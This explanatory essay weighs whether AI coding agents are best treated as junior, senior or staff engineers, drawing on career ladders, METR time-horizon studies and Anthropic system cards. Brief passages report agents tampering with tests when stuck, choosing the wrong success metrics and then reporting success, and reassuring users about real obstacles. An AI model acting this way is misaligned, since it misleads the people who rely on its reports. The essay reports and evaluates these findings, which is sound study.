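# Delegating work to AI agents, junior staff and senior staff: where the comparison holds and where it fails

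## What is being compared when an agent is called a junior or a senior engineer?

Delegation means giving someone else a task and the authority to make some of the decisions in it. Managers have long delegated to people, and programmers now also delegate to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, so they can take many steps toward a goal without a new instruction for each. In some teams, agents already write nearly all the code. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, James Russo (2026) described leading engineers at the video company HeyGen for at least a year without writing implementation code by hand. Russo usually first sees the code in a pull request, a set of proposed changes submitted for review, and still reads the changes there.

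Most people who start delegating work to an AI agent decide how to treat it by comparing it to a familiar kind of coworker. For a couple of years the usual comparison was to a junior engineer, but more recently some people have compared it to a senior engineer. Each label suggests how much to explain, how closely to check the work and how far to trust the agent, and this advice can be bad even when the label sounds right.

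### What a delegator does

The delegator, the person who hands over the task and receives the result, has to brief the worker, decide how much freedom to allow, check what comes back, and correct it. Oren Eini, who started the database RavenDB, describes learning this in *15+ years of working with coding agents*. Once the project had somewhere between five and ten full-time developers, Eini could no longer follow every line. He would hand over a feature knowing that the developer would build it differently, that it might need a review cycle or two, and that a job he thought of as two hours would take days. For months there seemed to be no progress. Then, within a month or two, the teams all finished at about the same time, having produced far more than he could have written alone.

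Eini now delegates to Anthropic's Claude in much the same way. He supplies the overall direction, the architectural constraint and a description of what counts as done, then reviews the output. The difference he notices is that the work comes back faster, while the design is still fresh in his mind, so a wrong turn wastes little time.

How much freedom a worker gets depends mostly on how the delegator words the brief. *Your Coding Agent Is a Junior Engineer Who Never Reads the Tests*, an essay from May 2026, compares two briefs for the same job. One is to make a named function in a named file return UTC instead of local time, and to update three callers. The other is to "clean up the timezone handling". The delegator has already made nearly every decision in the narrow brief, while the broad one leaves the worker to find out what is wrong, how much to change and when to stop. The essay advises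 against giving agents broad briefs like this.

### What the ranks mean

Engineering companies grade their staff by roughly this difference. Holloway's *Job Titles and Levels* points out that "seniority" can refer to the authority of a role, a person's total experience or their time at one company, so formal career ladders are more useful than the everyday word. Dropbox made its ladder public in July 2021, as Todi (2021) explained in *Sharing our Engineering Career Framework with the world*, and revised it in 2023.

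Dropbox's *IC1 Software Engineer* ("IC" stands for individual contributor) describes the lowest level, where the engineer carries out defined tasks, helps with problems whose solutions are already defined, works under specific guidance and goes to the manager when stuck on a decision. In Dropbox's *IC2 Software Development Engineer in Test*, the problem is still defined in advance, but the engineer chooses the solution. In *IC3 Software Development Engineer in Test*, the problems themselves are "ambiguous, open-ended". *IC4 Machine Learning Engineer* adds independent technical decisions under open-ended requirements, roadmaps for larger projects and the mentoring of less experienced colleagues. These descriptions cover different specialties, but they show a fairly clear progression toward more independence.

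A British career ladder from the Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP) makes a similar distinction. FEDIP's *Junior Developer* repeatedly describes someone "undertaking learning and practice", while its *Senior Developer* describes someone who understands the whole system, teaches it to others and coaches juniors.

Here, a junior engineer is someone in their first years of work who gets well-specified tasks and regular review. A senior engineer is someone others trust to take on loosely specified problems and decide whether and how to solve them. A staff engineer ranks above a senior engineer. Engineers at higher ranks can take on less defined problems and need less help with them. Speed and breadth of knowledge have little to do with rank.

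Dropbox expects even an engineer at its lowest level, IC1, to ask questions to clarify expectations, raise concerns about a suspected fault in the service, and own mistakes and learn from them. People who use "junior" to mean "not very good yet" tend to forget these expectations. A worker might match the narrow scope of an IC1's job without meeting them.

### Supervision by task

Rank is a rough guide to how closely to supervise someone. Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, argued this in *High Output Management* (1983), where he called the idea task-relevant maturity. Lighthouse's *The Most Important Management Concept You're Missing* reproduces a passage in which Grove tells managers to base their monitoring on the subordinate's "experience with a specific task and his prior performance with it", and to ease off as the work improves. General ability is the wrong measure, because a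 senior engineer in the first week on an unfamiliar payments system needs watching, while a junior who has fixed the same sort of bug twenty times mostly doesn't.

The reading notes in Open Source Ecology's *High Output Management* describe a sequence of management styles. At low maturity, the manager tells the employee what to do, by when and how. As maturity increases, the two talk the work through, with more encouragement and less instruction. At high maturity, they agree on objectives and the manager only monitors. The manager never stops monitoring, because Grove considers delegating without it to be abdicating. The book still has a following in software, and GitLab's *High Output Management*, a page in the company's staff handbook, recommends it to managers above any other.

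Grove was writing about people, but if the right amount of supervision varies from task to task even for one person, there may be no single answer to whether an agent is a junior or a senior.

### What an agent is

In *My AI Adoption Journey*, Mitchell Hashimoto (2026), the programmer behind the terminal application Ghostty, defines an agent as a language model that can chat and "invoke external behavior in a loop". At a minimum, it must be able to read files, run programs and make web requests.

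Suppose the delegator asks an agent to fix a failing test. A program surrounding the model sends it the request and a list of available tools. The model produces text that includes a request to use a tool, say to open the test file. The program opens the file and adds its contents to what the model has received so far. The model uses this longer text to produce its next step, perhaps an edit, then a command to run the test again. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another tool request, or until the program or the delegator stops it.

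A model can only work from what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. What an agent learns in a session, meaning one continuous run, is lost afterwards unless a person or the agent writes it down. These notes usually go in an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which holds standing rules and project facts that the agent reads at the start of each session. Hashimoto says each line in Ghostty's file addresses a particular bad behavior. The agent gets the rest of its knowledge of a project from the prompt, the files it opens, and what it can discover in the code.

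The comparison is therefore between an engineer and the whole arrangement of model, tools, surrounding program and files. *Your Coding Agent Is a Junior Engineer Who Never Reads the Tests* cites a benchmark on which several products ran the same model, and the best solved 17 more of the 731 problems than its closest rival. The essay exaggerates when it calls such results wildly different, since the gap is about two percentage points. But the difference came from something other than the model.

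### The rival comparisons

Hashimoto compared AI to junior engineers in June 2025, in a recorded conversation that the editor company Zed published as *Agentic Engineering in Action* (2025). His advice for coaching juniors was to pick a narrow, clearly defined task and put plenty of guardrails around it, "like bowling with bumpers". In his experience, juniors fail badly when they get a vague, open-ended problem instead, and he put AI "in that state right now". His comparison is about how to brief an agent, and "right now" limits it to the time he was speaking. "Skilled junior" would be a fair name for the worker he had in mind, because in the same conversation he rated agents almost perfect at restructuring existing code, pretty bad at architecture, and hopeless at anything beyond trivial changes in the programming language Zig. In Grove's terms, this worker would have a different level of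 maturity for each of the three tasks.

By February 2026 Hashimoto was instead describing the agent as "my kind of stupid and yet mysteriously productive robot friend". He mentioned juniors only in a footnote, where he worried about how they would form skills. His advice on briefing had hardly changed. He recommended giving each clear task its own session, and separating planning from execution when the request is vague.

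Eini compares an agent to a junior developer "who is also a savant". It has read everything and quickly produces working code across a huge range of subjects, but then misreads the intent or optimizes for the wrong thing. He doesn't despair over this, since human developers need review cycles too. He suggests that people who want more from agents would gain more from studying project management than from polishing their instruction files.

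In *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*, Avdi Grimm thinks we should stop comparing agents to juniors. Grimm recalls telling an agent to use the "Table Data Gateway" pattern, a standard way of organizing access to a database, and the agent got it right the first time. A junior would have needed far more guidance. But correcting an agent won't make it better next time, so Grimm likens it to Jason Bourne, the film spy who has lost his memory but can still use his skills when he needs them. Grimm admits that the likeness fails when an agent gets stuck, because a spy would find a way out, while the agent piles up code and may tamper with the tests, even when explicitly told not to.

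Ryan McCue, who uses coding agents daily and has managed juniors, proposes a comparison similar to the spy in *Stop Treating AI Tools Like Junior Developers*, "an extremely capable contractor with amnesia between engagements". A manager gives a junior some tasks because the junior will learn from them. For the contractor, McCue sorts tasks by whether a single briefing can specify them fully and how much unwritten company knowledge they need. No manager would give a junior five tasks at once, but a contractor can take five self-contained ones. Eini and McCue have both managed people but drew nearly opposite lessons from it, Eini to trust the manager's habits and McCue to trust a complete written brief.

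The comparison to a senior engineer came from OpenAI, which sells the coding agent Codex. According to *OpenAI calls Codex a senior engineer*, a post on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, the head of the Codex team announced at the company's DevDay event in 2025 that "Codex is now a senior engineer", so people should "ask it to do its own paperwork too". The post supports this with internal figures showing that 92% of OpenAI's technical staff used Codex daily and that those engineers shipped 70% more pull requests a week. On any published career ladder, the test of a senior engineer is how they handle an ill-defined problem, but these figures measure only use and output. In VentureBeat's *The most important OpenAI announcement you probably missed at DevDay 2025*, the same team lead, Thibault Sottiaux, more modestly described Codex as "a little bit like a human teammate", without giving it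 a rank.

In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, Edward Yang (ezyang, 2026) describes a difference between the two roles that better models won't remove by themselves. If you asked an agent for a command-line calculator, you'd be annoyed to get a crash reporter and a usage-tracking system too. But leaving them out of a networked product with real users might be negligent. A senior engineer works out which case applies and acts without being asked, while an assistant is expected to put the instruction first. Yang also imagines a very senior engineer hired to lead a multi-year project, who would spend the first weeks reading code, talking to people and doing small starter tasks. An agent that began by asking about partner teams and the organization's priorities for the half-year would seem odd. So being senior depends partly on other people granting the role, and an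 agent could have the ability for years without anyone letting it act as a senior engineer.

Others object to the junior label on behalf of juniors. McKenna, in *Stop Calling AI a "Junior Engineer"*, makes two complaints. The first is that the label is inaccurate, because juniors grow, take responsibility and question a specification that seems wrong, and language models don't. Part of this is out of date, since McKenna says models can't ask for clarification and McCue's contractor does so routinely. The second complaint is that companies that think of a tool as a junior will invest less in the people who could become seniors. That could be true even if the label were entirely accurate. Maes, in *Mama, ooh, I am not AI*, also finds that the comparison undervalues beginners, but concedes that it would be less hurtful if it meant only that agents now do work once given to juniors.

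### What developers do with the junior label

These are all essays and remarks by people describing their own habits. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) could compare what developers said with what they did. They interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Google's Gemini CLI agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each developer chose to add a feature that lets users update their profiles, set up a new project, or fix an upload function that mixed up different users' files. The task descriptions didn't mention security, though each task involved it.

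Interviewees often compared the AI to a junior colleague. One developer treated it "as my colleague who is slightly a junior engineer" and added, "I trust him, but not 100%". People who talked this way were more likely to describe careful review and less likely to report accepting code wholesale. The difference was smaller when they were actually coding. None of the 14 participants put a security requirement in the first prompt, and only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One of them saw that the generated code took the user's identity from the submitted data, which let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues conclude that thinking of the AI as a junior colleague affects how engineers describe their practice more reliably than it affects the practice itself.

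That seems right, but the evidence is limited. The sample is tiny, nobody in it had more than five years' experience, and one participant said he would not have been satisfied with the same output in his actual job. Nobody observed these developers briefing a human junior, either. They might also leave security out of that briefing and count on the junior to ask about it.

People who used the label also reached opposite conclusions about what to hand over. One participant would give an agent project setup "without any thought" but would never let it debug. In the Zed conversation, Hashimoto used debugging as his model example of a task to delegate, with the agent going off to find out why something is happening.

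### A test for the comparisons

A comparison that fits contradictory practices gives little guidance, so the test from here on is a practical one. A comparison is good if it correctly predicts how to brief, check, correct and trust the worker. Whether an agent really understands the code, or resembles a young person in other ways, matters only where it changes one of those four. The rivals do make different predictions:

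| Comparison | Brief | Check | Correct | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | A narrow problem with guardrails | Closely at first, then less | Explain the reason, and expect it to stick | Grows with the record |
| Junior who is also a savant (Eini) | Direction, constraints, what "done" looks like | Every result, while the design is fresh | Several quick rounds | High for knowledge, low for grasp of intent |
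| Amnesiac spy (Grimm) | In expert terms, without teaching | Especially when the agent is stuck | Fix the work; expect no growth | High for skill, low for self-awareness |
| Contractor with amnesia (McCue) | Complete, every time | Equally hard every time | Rewrite the brief | Within one engagement only |
| Senior engineer | A goal, with the method left open | Results more than steps | Discuss it as with a colleague | Extends to things nobody asked for |

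The same agent can rate as a junior in one column and a senior in another. It might need a junior's brief on one task and only a senior's level of checking on another, and Grove's rule suggests scoring the comparisons task by task.

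## Are agents' abilities those of a junior or of a senior?

Asking whether agents are junior or senior assumes that they acquire abilities in a certain order, as people mostly do. An engineer who can redesign a payments system has almost certainly already learned to read an error message, to run a program before describing what it does, and to stop repeating a command that keeps failing. A manager who has seen someone do hard work therefore doesn't test them on easy work. Ranks are useful mostly because managers can infer from them hundreds of abilities that nobody has checked separately.

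Senior staff aren't better than junior staff at everything. Some staff engineers can no longer lay out a web page, and some juniors know a new framework better than anyone else on the team. But colleagues can usually guess a person's gaps from what they have worked on, and the person will usually admit to them.

### Hard tasks without the easy ones

Agents don't follow this order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long account of the company's tests on the model, reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's chapter on risk, reports that the model beat top human performance on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, and on one it made code run 399 times faster. But when the same model helped write a tutorial, it made four factual errors over 38 turns of conversation. It could correct itself when prompted, but it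 hadn't checked before writing. When asked how a programming interface behaved, it gave two confident explanations that contradicted each other, though a single call to the interface would have settled the question.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Mythos 5.1, reports a similar pair of findings. Anthropic gave the model known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks, in a test setup that lacked some of the browser's usual defenses. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts at this task, which normally takes a specialist. In everyday use at Anthropic, however, the model sometimes kept trying an action that wasn't working, or destroyed its own work.

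Training explains part of this. People learn hard skills by building on easier ones, which determines the order in which they learn them. Much of a model's recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method, because a computer can check the answers in those fields. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to become clear. An agent's abilities may therefore depend on how easily a machine can score the work, which has little to do with how hard people find it. This can't be the full explanation, since the model didn't check its answer to the question about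 the programming interface, even though checking would have been very easy.

The pattern also differs between models. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee breaks this score down by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top overall score, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A team that knows one model's weaknesses therefore can't assume that the next model will share them.

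### What a time horizon measures

The most quoted measurement of agents' ability is based on human working time. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To get the number, METR first times people with the relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. Models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

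P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and the agent may need far less time for them than a person does.

A 50% success rate is low for delegated work. Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours and β is 1, chosen here for easy arithmetic. The curve then gives 80% success on tasks that take a person 10 hours, about 95% on two-hour tasks, and 99% on 24-minute tasks. A delegator who hears that an agent "can do a week's work" may expect to get a finished job back after a week. On these numbers, half of the week-long jobs would fail, and the delegator would still have to find out which ones.

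The horizons have grown very quickly. The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the method published in January, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
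| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025.

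The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR's January set had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the other times. Cotra, who works at METR, writes of the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, "I don't take the specific number literally". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation with the uncertainty about human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one work week could become two days or more than two weeks.

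METR's curve is based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for a model as they take people longer, which is a version of the idea that abilities arrive in order. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the curve from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about two minutes and 30 minutes of human time, the difficulty for the models hardly rose at all. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. On average, the longer tasks in this set do get harder for models as they take people longer, which supports talking about an agent's general level. But these are mostly software tasks that a program can score, where agents are most predictable.

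Outside that set of tasks, the horizons look much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI in their own research work. Naam used each model's score on the Epoch index to estimate its METR-style horizon at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates are extrapolations, and the companies may not define a "task" as METR does, so the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by differences in definition alone.

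How long a task takes is also a poor guide to the seniority it requires, because career ladders like Dropbox's grade engineers by how loosely defined their problems are. A task that can be scored automatically is already well defined, even if it would take a month. METR's latest task set includes some more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that required judgment than on coding.

### Paid projects and office work

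The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring whether someone would pay for the result. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and the score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

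That is a very large change in 13 months, and opinions of agents formed in 2025 are out of date. The standard is also high, since most people don't expect a beginner to match a professional's finished work. Even so, a freelancer who delivered acceptable work on two projects in five wouldn't keep many clients. The client could at least expect a person to fail on the difficult projects, but an agent's overall success rate doesn't show whether its failures follow the same pattern.

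Freelance projects suit agents fairly well because the client has to write a brief that an outsider can follow. Work inside an organization often has no such brief. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index. One of those two was Fable 5.2, which, according to Anthropic, had taken 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line. No employer would expect a person who could do that to fall short at ordinary office work.

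### Anthropic's comparisons with its own staff

Anthropic has compared its models directly with its researchers and engineers, because its safety policy requires extra attention to models that could take over AI research. In April, it asked 18 staff members about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding, the tools and programs around the model (see *Section 2*). When they compared it with senior colleagues, they found it weaker at, among other things, managing its own work over a week and understanding the organization's priorities.

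Seventeen of 18 people wouldn't give an entry-level job to a model that outperformed top humans on every automated research task in Anthropic's tests. The survey is small, though, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which made the model. In May, METR (2026) criticized a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. An entry-level researcher at Anthropic is also probably a good deal stronger than the junior engineer most delegators have in mind.

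By September Anthropic was relying mainly on its experience using the models. After extensive daily use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". "Especially" suggests the gap was smaller for junior staff, but Anthropic didn't say by how much. It also noted that the model's weaknesses were more modest than those of some earlier models. Anthropic's threshold is very high. A model would have to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, so one that could do nine tenths of everyone's work might still fall short.

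Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, built from its own past problems. It gives the model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a date when something had gone wrong. The model has to find the root cause, which the snapshot doesn't contain, and another model grades its answer against the cause that engineers later identified.

Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, and perhaps much more. The September card refers readers to the company's August risk report for details. Anthropic's engineers solved the problems in the set, so a full replacement for them should solve nearly all of them too. The other 15 points presumably allow for faulty grading and for clues missing from the snapshot. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%, which is evidence that it could not fully replace the staff. Reaching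 85% would have been weaker evidence that it could, because engineers don't only find the causes of known problems. They also have to notice problems and decide which ones deserve the time.

CoBench is close to real work, but its ranking of models calls for some caution. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short during the test.

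In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the company again judged that it had not crossed its threshold for automated research. A model that could fully replace Anthropic's research staff would cross that threshold, so the company must still have thought that its newest model couldn't. Mowshowitz disputes the decision, but his reason is the evidence that research was speeding up, which is the other way to cross the threshold.

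### Faster research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

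The central estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

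METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and said it hadn't observed such an effect from current ones.

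Agents that can't replace an entry-level colleague could still nearly double the pace of a leading laboratory, because speed has little to do with rank. A research group would go much faster with thousands of assistants who could write experiments, run them and track down faults overnight, even if people still had to decide which experiments were worth running. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before release, it similarly expected that the model would noticeably speed up researchers and automate some of their work, but probably couldn't reliably run a frontier research project of several weeks by itself. The November estimate is compatible with agents of almost any rank, provided that there are enough of them and that people give them the right work.

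### "Another staff-level engineer"

One early user said that Fable 5.2 was like "another staff-level engineer", which is a rank above senior. Yet Anthropic had just judged that the same model couldn't replace its research staff. Both judgments can be accurate, because the user was comparing the model to an engineer, while Anthropic was assessing whether it could replace research staff.

Anthropic asked whether the model could do everything its staff do. The user, by saying "another", was describing what the model added to a team that still had its other engineers. Someone on that team had noticed the problem, knew why it mattered to the company, gave it to the agent and decided whether the answer was good enough. People tend to take the most difficult technical problems to a staff engineer, such as a migration that nobody else will touch or a fault that three other people have failed to fix.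 Fable 5.2 can be extraordinary at these tasks. Anthropic says the model helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A user who mostly gives it such work will therefore mostly see it perform like a staff engineer.

People also tend to overestimate how much an agent helps them. In April Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The two figures measure different things, since a faster engineer still has to wait for experiments and other people, but METR suspected that the staff's estimates were also too high. Early users are not a random sample either, and a company launching a product has no reason to publicize the disappointed ones. When the company has to decide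 whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, it instead has an incentive to understate the model's abilities, so a reader might treat both kinds of report with a little caution.

The senior label is the better guide to which tasks are worth trying with an agent. A delegator who treated Fable 5.2 as a junior would not have given it the migration. But the label is misleading when the delegator takes success at one task as assurance about the next. Delegators can expect a person who has carried out a difficult migration to describe it correctly in the documentation. An agent's success at the migration is only weak evidence that it will do so, and the delegator needs to have seen how it handles documentation before relying on it for that.

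## Do agents have judgment and taste?

When people reject an agent's work for a reason other than a bug, they often say the agent lacks judgment or taste. They use the two words almost interchangeably, and they also use them when the agent chose badly because it lacked information. A delegator needs to know whether information was missing, because a longer brief can supply it but may not help an agent that had the information and still chose badly.

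Judgment means choosing well when feedback is sparse, late or hard to get. It includes deciding what to check, when to stop and when to question the task. An engineer who spends a week speeding up a program that nobody uses has poor judgment. Taste means recognizing the best of several workable options before results can show which is best. An engineer who speeds up the right program, but with a design that colleagues dread changing, has poor taste.

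### Ruling out missing context

The way to tell these apart is to give the agent everything a senior colleague would know and see whether it still chooses badly.

Suppose a company sells concert tickets, and every night a program sends each venue a report of its sales. The report usually takes about 50 minutes, but on busy nights it now runs past the one-hour limit for all jobs, and the system stops it. The delegator asks an agent to make the report finish reliably. The agent builds a cache that stores running totals and updates them with every sale, so the program no longer has to add up all the sales each night. The change takes 400 lines of code, the tests pass, and the report now finishes in three minutes.

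A senior engineer rejects the agent's fix. The company will replace the report with a live web page in six weeks, so the sensible fix was a one-line change raising the time limit to two hours. The agent didn't know about the replacement. To test whether that explains its choice, the delegator starts a new session with the same request and adds what the senior engineer knows, such as the replacement date, how busy the next six weeks will be and who reads the report. The brief should also include plenty of irrelevant facts, because including only the decisive one would reveal the answer.

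If the agent now raises the limit, it only lacked context before. If it builds the cache again despite being told that the company will throw the work away in six weeks, its judgment is poor.

The delegator can also leave the replacement plan out of the brief and put it in a document the agent can open. A good senior engineer would probably ask whether the report would stay in use before writing 400 lines for it. If an agent chooses well when the brief includes the plan but never looks for it otherwise, the agent can weigh facts but has poor judgment about which facts to find out.

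To test taste, suppose instead that the company is keeping the report. The agent could build the cache, or it could add an index to the database, which lets the program find each venue's sales without searching the whole table. Both are fast enough and give the right totals tonight. Most experienced engineers would prefer the index, because the cache is a second copy of the sales figures, and sooner or later someone will correct a sale and forget to update the copy. The agent can't discover this problem with any test it runs this week. If it knows all about the system and still regularly picks the cache, it probably has poor taste.

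The test is harder to run than it sounds because senior colleagues know things they have never written down and may not be able to state. A useful control is to give the same brief to a good engineer from another company. If that person also builds the cache, the brief was missing information. Most evaluations of agents weren't designed to separate poor judgment from missing information, so a poor result often leaves some doubt about whether the agent knew enough.

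### Open-ended research

The clearest evidence on judgment comes from AI research, where METR has given the same models tightly scored and open-ended work. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 over ten working days before its release in September. One task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model the fastest. Each attempt produces a number that shows whether the last change helped. In a second task, Sunlight, the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. METR also used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which tests conceptual reasoning with a dataset of rated arguments.

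Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the speedrun. It also generally outperformed public models on Sunlight and LMCA, but remained below expert level. These evaluations needed the most judgment, according to the findings Anthropic printed in the model's system card, and the Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had the same impression of the model. METR suspects that much of AI research provides less feedback than evaluations do, and that this feedback takes more resources to get. Researchers have to predict which experiment will be informative, and often have to invent their own way of checking whether they are on the right track.

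Missing context seems unlikely to explain the LMCA result, because an argument usually contains most of what a reader needs to assess it. There are other reasons for caution. METR called its assessment preliminary, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and let the company review and edit the summary. It also thought that Anthropic might have trained the model specifically on tasks like the speedrun, in which case practice explains part of the contrast. "Below expert level" would also describe junior engineers and most senior ones.

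METR's test of an earlier model shows the poor judgment more clearly. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated before had failed. On a separate open-ended research task, however, it made "poor choices around which metrics of success to focus on" and which information to prioritize. This is a serious fault in a fast worker, because an agent that has picked the wrong measure can spend hours improving it and then report success. At the ticket company, it would report the drop from 50 minutes to three as an achievement.

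METR then tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, the newest model, in September. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a machine can score, mostly because of its speedrun results and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. The most useful evidence about the model's judgment comes from a set of tests in biology.

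### Weak questions, weak answers

Anthropic asks biologists to plan difficult projects with its models, partly to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic reported that in these tests Mythos 5.1 "extends whatever framing the user supplies rather than challenging it", so weak questions produced weak answers. The model's plans were too optimistic, it reassured people about real obstacles, and it missed how errors add up over a long program. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working, has only about a 36% chance of working as a whole, but someone who looks at each step separately will find nothing alarming.

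A software team could easily meet the same problem. The request at the ticket company was to make the report finish reliably. An agent that extends this framing looks only for ways to do that. It would have to challenge the framing to ask how much longer anyone will need the report.

When the testers objected to a plan, the model readily revised it. It could evidently use the relevant knowledge, but only after someone raised the objection. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of the errors, while other users tended to carry them forward. Readiness to revise doesn't prove judgment, because an agent that yields to every objection will also abandon a good plan. A delegator can check for this by objecting to a correct recommendation.

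Some of Anthropic's evidence is more favorable. Its STEM Fellows, scientists working at the company, said the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad ones, though they needed their own expertise to ask questions in a useful way. In a scored test, models had to predict which modified virus shells would assemble properly, using training data that came partly from a different type of the virus. Anthropic credited both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 with good scientific judgment in handling this potentially misleading data. The model may be better at weighing the ideas and data it is given than at noticing that the question is wrong.

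Anthropic's testers also came close to running the test for missing context when they tried better prompts and tools. These reduced the weaknesses somewhat, but the shortage of new ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Inadequate information and instructions therefore explain only part of the poor performance. The testers generally used a version of the model without its usual training to avoid harm, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version.

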